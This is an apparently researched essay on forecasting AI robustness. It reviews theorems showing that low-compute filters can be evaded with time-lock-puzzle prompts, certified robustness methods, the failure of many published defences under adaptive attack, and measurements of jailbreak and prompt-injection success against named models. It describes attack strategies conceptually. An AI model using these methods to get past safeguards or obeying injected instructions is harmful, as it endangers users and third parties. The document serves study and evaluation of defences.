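Developers often put a filter in front of a language model to block harmful requests, and they want the filter to use much less computation than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models have no reliable filter of this kind. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to create but take a known minimum of computing time to read. An attacker can hide a harmful request as a puzzle inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter can't detect that the prompt contains one.

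They also proved versions for slower filters, which can use any amount of time short of that needed to break the encryption. In these versions, the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key that the attacker uses to encrypt requests. The secret-key version assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is a weaker assumption than the existence of time-lock puzzles.

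A filter on the model's answers has more information, but it can fail too. For any model, Ball and colleagues can construct a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This result applies only where harm is hard to recognise, as in a long business plan whose cost-saving measures subtly exclude certain customers, and not where the forbidden outputs form a short, known list. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that checked each answer for a fixed set of secret values let none of them through in 15,000 attacks.

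Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may be contrived, but say that weaknesses that first looked artificial have later led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but the theorem shows only that no method of building low-compute filters works for every model. A filter designed for one model might work well, and the theorem does not cover filters that can inspect the model's internal workings.

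Work in 2026 has broadened these results but has not removed that limitation. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem about answers in a more general framework but still relies on a specially constructed model. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) applies similar reasoning to filters that can make only a limited number of statistical queries.

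### What researchers can prove about one classifier

Checking exactly whether any small change to an input could alter an ordinary neural network's answer is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues point out, so it quickly becomes impractical as the network grows. Researchers who want certified robustness therefore modify the classifier to make the proof easier.

One such method, randomized smoothing, works with any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it guarantees. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise of strength σ to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Suppose the winning label has a share *p*_A of the votes and the runner-up has *p*_B. No alteration smaller than the following radius can change the winner:

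*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the vote splits 90% to 10%, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. A 99% to 1% split would raise it to 1.16. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.0 would allow an attacker to turn one pixel from black to white or change 1,000 pixels by 8/255 each.

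The guarantee holds because a small alteration barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds largely overlap and the vote can change only gradually. The classifier estimates the vote from a sample, which leaves a small chance of error and requires a lot of computation for each prediction. Stronger noise allows a larger radius but also obscures the picture. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 1.0, the figures were 37% and 57%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from first removing the noise with an image generator, then using a classifier trained to handle the generator's mistakes.

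The alternative is to build a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The gap between its two highest scores, divided by √2, is then a certified radius, which takes only one run of the network and involves no sampling. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, achieved the best recent results of this kind:

| Pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
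| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, trained for a larger radius | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, this is still below what smoothing achieved in 2019. The radii are also small compared with the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark, which allows each of an image's 3,072 numbers to change by up to 8/255. Changing all of them by that much amounts to a distance of 1.74, about four times the larger CIFAR-10 radius in the table.

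The ImageNet rows show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness at a given network size, but larger networks improve both. When Hu and colleagues made the network four times as wide in tests on 400 ImageNet classes, ordinary accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. So the trade-off in today's certified models comes at least partly from limited resources.

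Some higher figures are not directly comparable. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports more than 80% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 over a wide range of radii, but it measures distance differently. It also approximates the network as linear near each image, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is.

Even a sound certificate proves only that the classifier's answer stays the same within a certified radius of the input, and that answer may be wrong. The certifying program can also contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed program that certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although attackers could find adversarial examples within the certified radius.

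The gap is wider for language models because nearly all of them are transformers. The attention mechanism in a standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those certified for image networks. Researchers have certified some text classifiers against a limited number of edits, but an attacker attempting a jailbreak can rewrite the whole prompt.

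### Why these limits do not give a date

The theorems rule out some plans, such as protecting every possible model with a filter that uses far less compute than the model. But a forecast also needs a rate of progress, which a minimum amount of data or network size does not provide. If researchers lack the right algorithm, the fourth possibility on Bubeck and colleagues' list, they cannot use these bounds to estimate how long it will take to find.

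## Why many claimed defences failed later testing

Since theory gives no date, a forecaster might extrapolate from past progress, but only if the record of that progress is accurate. Researchers have often reported robustness their systems did not have. Three re-examinations between 2017 and 2020 covered 32 published defences, and 30 gave much less protection than claimed.

### Why a good test score proves little

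It is easier to show that a defence fails than that it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a critic needs only one successful attack, whereas the inventor has to show that no permitted attack succeeds. The usual limit on changes to CIFAR-10 images permits about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a single picture.

Inventors test their defences with programs that search for altered pictures that fool the network, and they usually use programs somebody else has written. Most of these programs search as adversarial training does, by calculating which direction to move each pixel to raise the loss. A defence can spoil this calculation without making the network any more robust. For example, Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that multiplying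 all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its answers, but can make the computer round the slope of the loss to zero, which leaves the search with no direction to follow. The same altered pictures still fool the network, which looks robust only because the program can't find them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it often happens by accident.

An adaptive evaluation is meant to catch such failures. Attackers who know how the defence works design attacks against it once it is final, restricted only by the threat model. Carlini and colleagues insist that attackers know the algorithm because a defender can't expect to keep it secret for long. A defence may rely on a secret value, as encryption relies on a key, but only if the defender can easily replace the value and attackers can't work it out by querying the system.

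Testing against a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look more robust than it is, even when independent teams supply the attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest in which teams entered 107 defences and 156 attacks. The winning defence correctly classified 95% of altered pictures on average, but only 12% against the attack that hurt it most. The best worst-case score was 54%, from a team that finished 24th. The worst case is the better guide to robustness because a real attacker would choose the most damaging attack.

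Even 12% was an overestimate, because the attacking teams could not inspect the defences. The winners published their method at a leading conference in 2018. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested it with full knowledge of the network and reduced its accuracy to 0%, using smaller changes than the winners had considered. The only other defence presented there as resistant to a fully informed attacker also fell to 0%.

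### What the re-examinations found

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors, which are meant to recognise and reject altered pictures. Against an attacker who knew about the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten digits. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

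Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to resist a fully informed attacker but offered no proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and of these, six failed completely and one failed partly. One defence combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding pixels, and its inventors claimed 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When retested, it scored 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training reached alone. The inventors had trained their network against a weak attack, which left it vulnerable to stronger ones.

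Researchers responded by testing their own defences adaptively. The share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. Almost all had been published with an adaptive evaluation, yet the team brought every one well below its claimed accuracy using existing techniques. Inventors had commonly reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. Twelve of the thirteen teams accepted the results, and the other did not reply.

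Language models have the same problem: *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past twelve published defences.

Croce and Hein found less bleak results in a broader sample. They ran AutoAttack, the standard test they designed, on 49 models from recent papers. All but one scored lower than reported, but most lost only a few points. Thirteen lost more than ten points, and eight of those lost more than thirty. Defences that add randomness did worse, losing more than ten points in seven of nine tests.

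The largest claims were the least reliable. Four of the CIFAR-10 models tested at the usual limit were originally reported to have more than 60% robust accuracy. In the later test, one lost three percentage points and the others fell below 37%, worse than the 44% that Madry and colleagues' 2018 model scored on the same test.

### How far a new claim should move a forecast

Suppose someone announces a defence that would, if it worked as described, bring the expected date of robust image classifiers forward by ten years. If a false claim leaves the forecast where it was, the forecaster should move the date by ten years multiplied by the chance that the claim is true. The record gives several estimates of that chance:

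| Past claims used as a guide | Claims that held up | Change in the expected date |
|---|---|---|
| All three re-examinations, 2017 to 2020 | 2 of 32 | 7.5 months |
| Carlini and Wagner, and Athalye and colleagues | 2 of 19 | 13 months |
| CIFAR-10 models claiming over 60%, tested by Croce and Hein | 1 of 4 | 2.5 years |
| All 49 models in Croce and Hein's main test | 36 of 49 | 7.3 years |

In the last two rows, a claim counts as holding up if the model lost no more than ten points. This standard is lenient because AutoAttack is not adaptive, and some of these models might do worse against an attack designed for them. The 49 models also include many variants of adversarial training with modest claims. Those claims will probably hold up, but an extra two points of accuracy would not bring the date forward by ten years.

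A new kind of defence with a dramatic result is more like the cases in the first two rows, and even those may overstate its chance of surviving later testing. Both survivors in the re-examinations used adversarial training, and the other 30 defences all failed. If those 30 were a random sample, the true survival rate for such defences could still be as high as about 10%, since 30 failures in a row would then happen about 4% of the time. A claim that would move the forecast by ten years if it held up would therefore move it by a year at most.

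However, the 30 defences were not a random sample, because the testers chose them. Tramèr and colleagues wanted each defence to illustrate a different idea, so where they expected two to fail in the same way, they took only one. This leaves out most variants of adversarial training and so exaggerates the failure rate, though they reported every defence they selected, whatever the result. Carlini and Wagner had less room to choose, since they took the first seven papers that proposed detectors. Athalye and colleagues covered a whole category at one conference but left out the two defences that came with proofs, so the low survival rate doesn't apply to certified robustness.

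Publication adds another bias. A team that fails to break a defence has little to publish, so defences that survive attack are probably under-reported. But many failures also go unreported. Carlini, Rando and colleagues note in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) that researchers rarely regard defeating a single defence as a contribution, so published attacks tend to cover eight or more at once. Their literature search found 1,652 papers that might propose defences against adversarial examples, and they confirmed 211 clearly different defences with public code. Researchers had publicly shown just over 30 peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, and nobody knows how well most of the others would withstand attack.

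An independent adaptive test should move a forecast much more than the original announcement. If six of 100 claims are true and skilled outsiders catch nine in ten of the false ones, the six true claims pass along with about nine false ones, so a claim that passes has about a 40% chance of being true. The hypothetical ten-year claim would then move the forecast by four years instead of about seven months. The nine-in-ten figure is a guess, but inventors' own adaptive tests clearly catch a far smaller share, since nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined had passed one. Habibi and colleagues' oscillator network should therefore barely affect a forecast until outsiders have tried hard to defeat it.

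### Better testing

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues ask inventors to state a threat model, to try as hard as they can to defeat their own defence, and to release their code and trained model. Releasing code makes re-testing much faster. When Athalye and colleagues did their study, only four of the nine teams had published complete code, and the re-testers spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. By 2020, all thirteen teams in Tramèr and colleagues' study had published their code or supplied it on request. Old code often stops working, though. *AutoAdvExBench* got code running for only 46 of its 211 papers, mostly because the software that the rest depended on was out of date.

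The guidelines include a checklist of common mistakes, with a warning that a useless defence could satisfy every item. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that researchers commonly treated five warning signs of gradient masking as a complete test, so that a defence showing none of them passed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that researchers mostly neglected the evaluation guidelines because they were hard to apply.

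A more useful check is to test the attack instead of the defence. The tester modifies the defended network so that every picture is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack that the defence's inventor used to see whether it finds them. An attack that misses examples known to exist is too weak to show that a defence works. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) applied this check to thirteen flawed evaluations and identified eleven as flawed. The two it missed contained programming errors.

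This check would have exposed the weakness of a 2024 defence that looked unusually promising. The defence needed no adversarial training, classified about 89% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and had 62% robust accuracy on AutoAttack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the original attack passed the check only 60% of the time. Their adaptive attack then reduced robust accuracy to 11%. A standard test like AutoAttack is therefore a minimum, as Croce and Hein also say.

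People who re-test defences also make mistakes. The attack in an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' report had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the defence's limit, and one of the defence's inventors found it. The corrected attack still defeated the defence, but such an error could wrongly discredit a good idea when the result is closer.

Contests and bounties give outsiders a reason to look for failures, which removes the conflict of interest in testing one's own work. An unclaimed prize is evidence of robustness, but its strength depends on the size of the prize and who tried to win it. AI systems are also starting to make re-testing easier. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that a combination of AI agents defeated 37% of its real-world defences in 2025, using models that are now well out of date.

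These habits have spread unevenly. *SoK* (2025) surveyed work on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training, and found that researchers considered an adaptive attacker for only about 58% of proposed defences. Researchers often test language model defences against a fixed set of old jailbreaks, and *The Attacker Moves Second* says adaptive evaluation in this field is worse than it was for image classifiers a decade ago.

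Adaptive testing also can't catch every error. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes an evaluation of a language-model safeguard in which the attack, prompts and judge stayed the same. The safeguard brought a significant benefit in either three of four test settings or none, depending only on what text the testers put into one of its internal inputs. A stronger attack would not have revealed the error, because the error was in what the safeguard could read during the test.

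### Whether the survivors have accumulated

These failures could also be a sign that the field is maturing. Cryptographers broke many of each other's designs too, and people trust today's ciphers largely because they have survived years of attack. If machine learning is maturing in the same way, the number of defences that survive testing should be growing.

In 2018, Madry and colleagues claimed 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for their adversarially trained model, and AutoAttack later reduced this by only three points. The gains since then, which brought the record to about 74%, have also held up under independent testing, so a forecaster can reasonably extrapolate from them.

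However, the number of different approaches that work has not grown. Zhang and colleagues count three: adversarial training, certified robustness and randomized smoothing, which they list separately from other certified methods. All three were in use by 2019. The 2024 defence would have been the fourth. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still names only adversarial training and certified defences based on smoothing as withstanding adaptive evaluation. It also notes that adversarial training for one threat model gives little protection under another.

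Designers of defences also seem to learn slowly from earlier failures. In a mature security field, a new design should at least resist known attacks. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences with known techniques in 2020, and four years later Zhang and colleagues did the same to a defence that mostly combined ideas that had failed before. They add that reviving an old idea can be worthwhile, since researchers at first tried adversarial training and wrongly dismissed it. The failure of one defence is therefore weak evidence against the idea behind it.

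The comparison with cryptography therefore fits improvements to adversarial training much better than the search for alternatives. Three lasting approaches appeared between 2013 and 2019, or about one every two years. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in the next seven years would have been only about 3%, so the rate has probably fallen. If it is now one a decade, the chance of a seven-year gap is about 50%. A much lower rate would also fit the record, so the record is little help in predicting when the next approach will arrive.

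## How language models changed the problem, and how fast their safeguards improve

The CIFAR-10 benchmark is well suited to forecasting because researchers agree on what the attacker may do and what counts as a success. Many of them turned to language models while the best CIFAR-10 results were still well below human performance, and they have found no equally clear way to measure progress on these models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. Their team includes Carlini and Tramèr, who had defeated many of the image defences, and it first circulated the argument in 2025. Testers have since published figures showing large gains for some safeguards and hardly any for others.

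### Why language models are harder to defend

It is harder to tell whether a jailbreak succeeded than whether a classifier's label is right, because a jailbreak succeeds only if the model's answer is harmful, and nobody has a formal definition of harm. Early researchers searched the answers for certain phrases. Most now ask another language model to judge, which Rando and colleagues consider circular. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless, and attackers can fool the judge as well as the model. If a developer defends a model with a filter that resembles the judge, the filter and the judge will tend to miss the same harmful answers, so the defence can get a nearly perfect score without working well.

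*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking of safeguards, measured how often its automated judge was wrong. The judge agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 answers. It counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the successful ones, and a third of those in biology. The people who labelled the answers were not experts in the subjects, so they couldn't check whether the instructions would have worked.

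Researchers also have no equivalent for language models of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. That limit makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" becomes the right answer and the attack has achieved nothing. But a developer who wants a language model never to help with a weapon wants this to hold for every input, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. Without a limit, teams can't easily compare their defences, and there is nothing definite to certify.

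Adversarial training is also harder for language models, because it needs an automatic search for damaging inputs. Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixel values can, and there is no formula for harm to guide the search. Rando and colleagues say that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. Developers therefore train mainly against attacks they already know, and nobody can measure how well a model would perform against the worst possible input.

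Anyone can download and retrain some language models, so some researchers are trying to build models that stay safe after retraining. To evaluate one, a tester has to search over changes to the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, which are often a thousand times as numerous as the values in an input. Nobody would test an image classifier against retraining, because the attacker could simply teach it to give wrong answers.

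It is easier to tell whether a prompt injection succeeded, since the agent either sent the attacker's email or didn't. But realistic tests are hard to build because the agent needs working tools and tasks that use them. Many researchers therefore simulate the tools and again rely on a language model as judge. An attack may also take effect only after several tool calls, and outside researchers often can't see what happened in between.

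Companies often update their hosted models, which run on the company's own computers, without announcing it. If an attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the company made the model more robust or only blocked that attack. They may not be able to repeat the original test, because the version they tested no longer exists.

### Arguments that the problem is easier than it looks

Rando and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. One is that preventing jailbreaks could be easier than classifying pictures. A classifier should answer "guacamole" only for pictures of guacamole, so it has to get the context right. A language model that must never give instructions for building explosives can refuse in every context. A developer might therefore find the internal activity that precedes such an answer and block it every time.

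They reply that "never" is hard to define and test because the same knowledge can take many forms, some of which look harmless on their own. Methods for detecting harmful internal activity also resemble the detectors for altered images that failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Researchers have already defeated some of these methods.

The argument is probably right for a narrow subject that few people need help with. It doesn't work for prompt injection, because an email assistant can't refuse to send email in every context. The assistant has to send a message when the user asks but not when a stranger does, which is closer to the classifier's problem.

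Another argument is that the field looks stuck because it now works on real security problems. Researchers always knew the pixel limit was artificial, and they could have invented an equally artificial limit for text. Rando and colleagues accept that real weaknesses are worth studying, but they want researchers seeking scientific understanding to choose small, well-defined problems, where they can tell whether a method is better.

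Some companies use several layers of imperfect safeguards, which may make failures rare enough even if no layer is robust on its own. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but they worry that outsiders can't properly test a complicated system whose design is partly secret, so serious weaknesses may go unnoticed.

The last argument is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this is generally true of ordinary attacks, but that the worst case has barely improved, since most models still give harmful answers to a determined attacker. Whether they are right depends on how much effort a successful attack takes.

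### Attack cost in hours

Attack cost, the time or money needed to defeat a safeguard, directly measures the safeguard's strength. Testers still have to decide which answers count as harmful, but they don't have to limit what the attacker writes. Like a robust accuracy score, the measured attack cost is an upper bound on the true value, because an untried attack might take less time or money.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested more than 30 leading AI systems by late 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

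The institute credits the improvement to new training methods, monitors that check conversations as they happen, and more work to find and fix universal jailbreaks. It had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

If the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak kept rising 40-fold every six months, it would rise by a factor of 40⁴, or about 2.6 million, in two years. Finding one for a model released in 2027 would then take about 18 million hours, or 9,000 years of full-time work, so jailbreaks would be a solved problem for practical purposes.

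Two measurements are too few to support this forecast. They fit a single jump as well as they fit steady exponential growth. A jump is more plausible if the gain came mostly from adding new layers of protection, because a company can add its first monitor only once.

The forecast is also extremely sensitive to the 10-minute figure. In that test, the expert used a weakness that was already public, whereas the later model required a new attack. If the expert had needed an hour to find the first weakness independently, the increase would have been sevenfold, and four such increases would multiply the time required by about 2,400 instead of 2.6 million.

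The institute did not name the two models. If they came from different companies, some of the 40-fold difference may reflect differences between the companies rather than progress over time. Models on the market at the same time can differ by about as much. In a November 2026 contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, attempts on the weakest model succeeded about 38 times as often as attempts on the strongest.

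Biological misuse is also one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, put the time needed at five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so someone who measured only the other content might have seen no progress.

Attackers also learn from each other and build better tools, so an hour of expert work in 2027 will probably achieve more than an hour in 2025. If safeguards became 40 times as hard to defeat while attackers became ten times as productive, the expert time needed to defeat them would rise only fourfold. The time needed to attack a particular model can also fall suddenly when somebody publishes a jailbreak, and rise again when the developer fixes it.

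The forecast already looks wrong. If the time needed to defeat a model kept growing 40-fold every six months, one released a year after the later of the two would take more than 11,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August 2026 that researchers were still consistently finding jailbreaks. The institute also warns that its report "should not be read as a forecast".

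### Attack cost in dollars

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard compares models more cleanly because all of them faced the same attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 known jailbreak components. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester designed another 500.

The attacks had to work on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Testers first ran each attack on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half of the requests in an area for some model, they tried it on 24 new requests from that area. If it passed again, they ran it on the full set of 72 to determine whether it was universal.

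| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5, so the dollar figures are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker would spend.

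The $14,000 figure is a statistical minimum that depends on both how strong the safeguards are and how much testing FAR.AI did. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be a few in a thousand. More failed attacks would raise the minimum even if the model stayed the same.

Timm and colleagues also left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the model's replies. They describe such methods as powerful but more complex and expensive. A score of zero is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding an adaptive evaluation.

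The leaderboard shows less about change over time. FAR.AI also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from the same two companies, and found no universal jailbreaks for them either, so the test is too easy to show whether their successors are any better. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-designed jailbreaks that worked in biology fell from ten to zero, but the numbers in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose.

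There is some evidence of improvement over a longer period. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a FAR.AI newsletter, reported critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Timm and colleagues say that the same companies' current safeguards have proved much more robust in recent tests, and attribute this to more than a year of work on layered defences. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, had worked on robustness for a decade and was until recently fairly pessimistic about stopping such misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

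FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that other developers could close the gap with publicly known methods. If so, the weaker models could catch up quickly. A forecaster could not infer from this how fast the strongest safeguards can improve, because their developers have no better safeguards to copy.

### What stronger safeguards cost users

A developer can make a model harder to attack by blocking more requests, including harmless ones, so a gain in robustness means little without a measure of usefulness. Anthropic uses classifiers to screen conversations with Claude Fable 5, and when one is triggered, a less capable model replies instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that the classifiers sometimes caught harmless requests.

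Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September 2026 with stronger hacking abilities, and Anthropic gave the model's classifiers a wider safety margin. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), the classifiers made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still blocked some harmless work and were more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That finding is encouraging, but it depends on how hard people looked and what Anthropic counts as critical.

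The company also offers the same model to approved users under the name Mythos, with fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Much of Fable's resistance in these areas therefore comes from the safeguards around the model. One drawback of these safeguards is worse performance on ordinary inputs, as with defended image classifiers.

Public contests are a useful check on developers' own results because outsiders have a reason to find failures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on its November 2026 contest, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Of these attempts, 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded, although only about a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures don't conflict with FAR.AI's zeros, because a single success is much easier to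 achieve than a universal jailbreak.

In December 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a safety index. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that a model's score combines the share of harmful requests it refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. A model that refused everything would therefore not come first. One of the index's five tests uses common jailbreaks, and the company plans to add more sophisticated ones in later versions.

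The index avoids part of the problem of defining harm by covering only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaving out subjects, such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgment. It is too new to reveal a trend, but later results could show whether models are becoming harder to attack without refusing more harmless requests.

### Prompt-injection rates

For prompt injection, developers usually report the share of attacks that succeed. Anthropic has published the most detailed series:

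| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports that attacks on competing models succeeded up to 92% of the time. TechFeed reports that Anthropic worked on the newer test with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The test uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and computer control.

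Only the last two rows are directly comparable. Between these two models, released at most a few months apart, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell by almost two thirds. The earlier fall from 4.7% to 0.5% doesn't measure progress, because the test changed in between. Anthropic dropped the older test because its models had nearly reached the best possible score. That is a sign of improvement, at least against the attacks in that test, but the change of test makes any long-term trend hard to estimate.

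A single attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 99%. Some situations are probably much harder to exploit than others, so many attempts fail for the same reason. An attacker who can choose the situation may therefore succeed far more often than average.

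Opus 5 did even better as a browser agent. No attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those were a random sample of the scenarios an agent meets, up to about 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable, and real attackers don't choose scenarios at random.

The next model, Claude Opus 5.5, shows that one kind of robustness can improve while another gets worse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

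Comparing companies is harder. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, which are attacks contained in material the model reads, so about one in 35 succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). This doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is less robust than Opus 5, because the companies used different attacks and tasks.

VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection results for four kinds of agent and showed the effect of repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of agent, based on known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Some developers have therefore published no trend to extrapolate.

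Even at the lowest success rates, many attacks succeed if attackers can make enough attempts. If an attacker sent one hostile email to a million assistants, and each had a 0.2% chance of obeying it, about 2,000 would obey. The harm would depend on what each of those assistants could do.

### Uneven progress

Averages can hide the differences between models that matter most to an attacker. Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. The rates for chemical and biological weapons are 1.4% and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later. The UK AI Security Institute finds that such differences usually reflect how much effort a company has put into its defences and which of its models it protects best.

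An attacker refused by one model can try another. If several models are capable enough for the attacker's purpose, the attacker only has to defeat the one with the weakest safeguards. Among the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, that costs $58, and the figure would not change if the two models with the strongest safeguards became a hundred times harder to defeat. A forecast for one company's safeguards may therefore greatly underestimate how easy it will be to get dangerous help from at least one model.

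Progress also varies by subject. The institute says this is because companies design some monitors for a single kind of misuse, and because a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to block. Cybersecurity misuse is hard to block because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. A new model can also get worse on some subjects. In multi-turn conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 handled requests about biological weapons better than its predecessor, but did worse on surveillance and influence operations.

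The gap is widest between hosted models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. A user running a downloaded model can switch off the monitors and cheaply remove its trained tendency to refuse. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to defeat than hosted ones. Because users can switch off external filters, Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without them.

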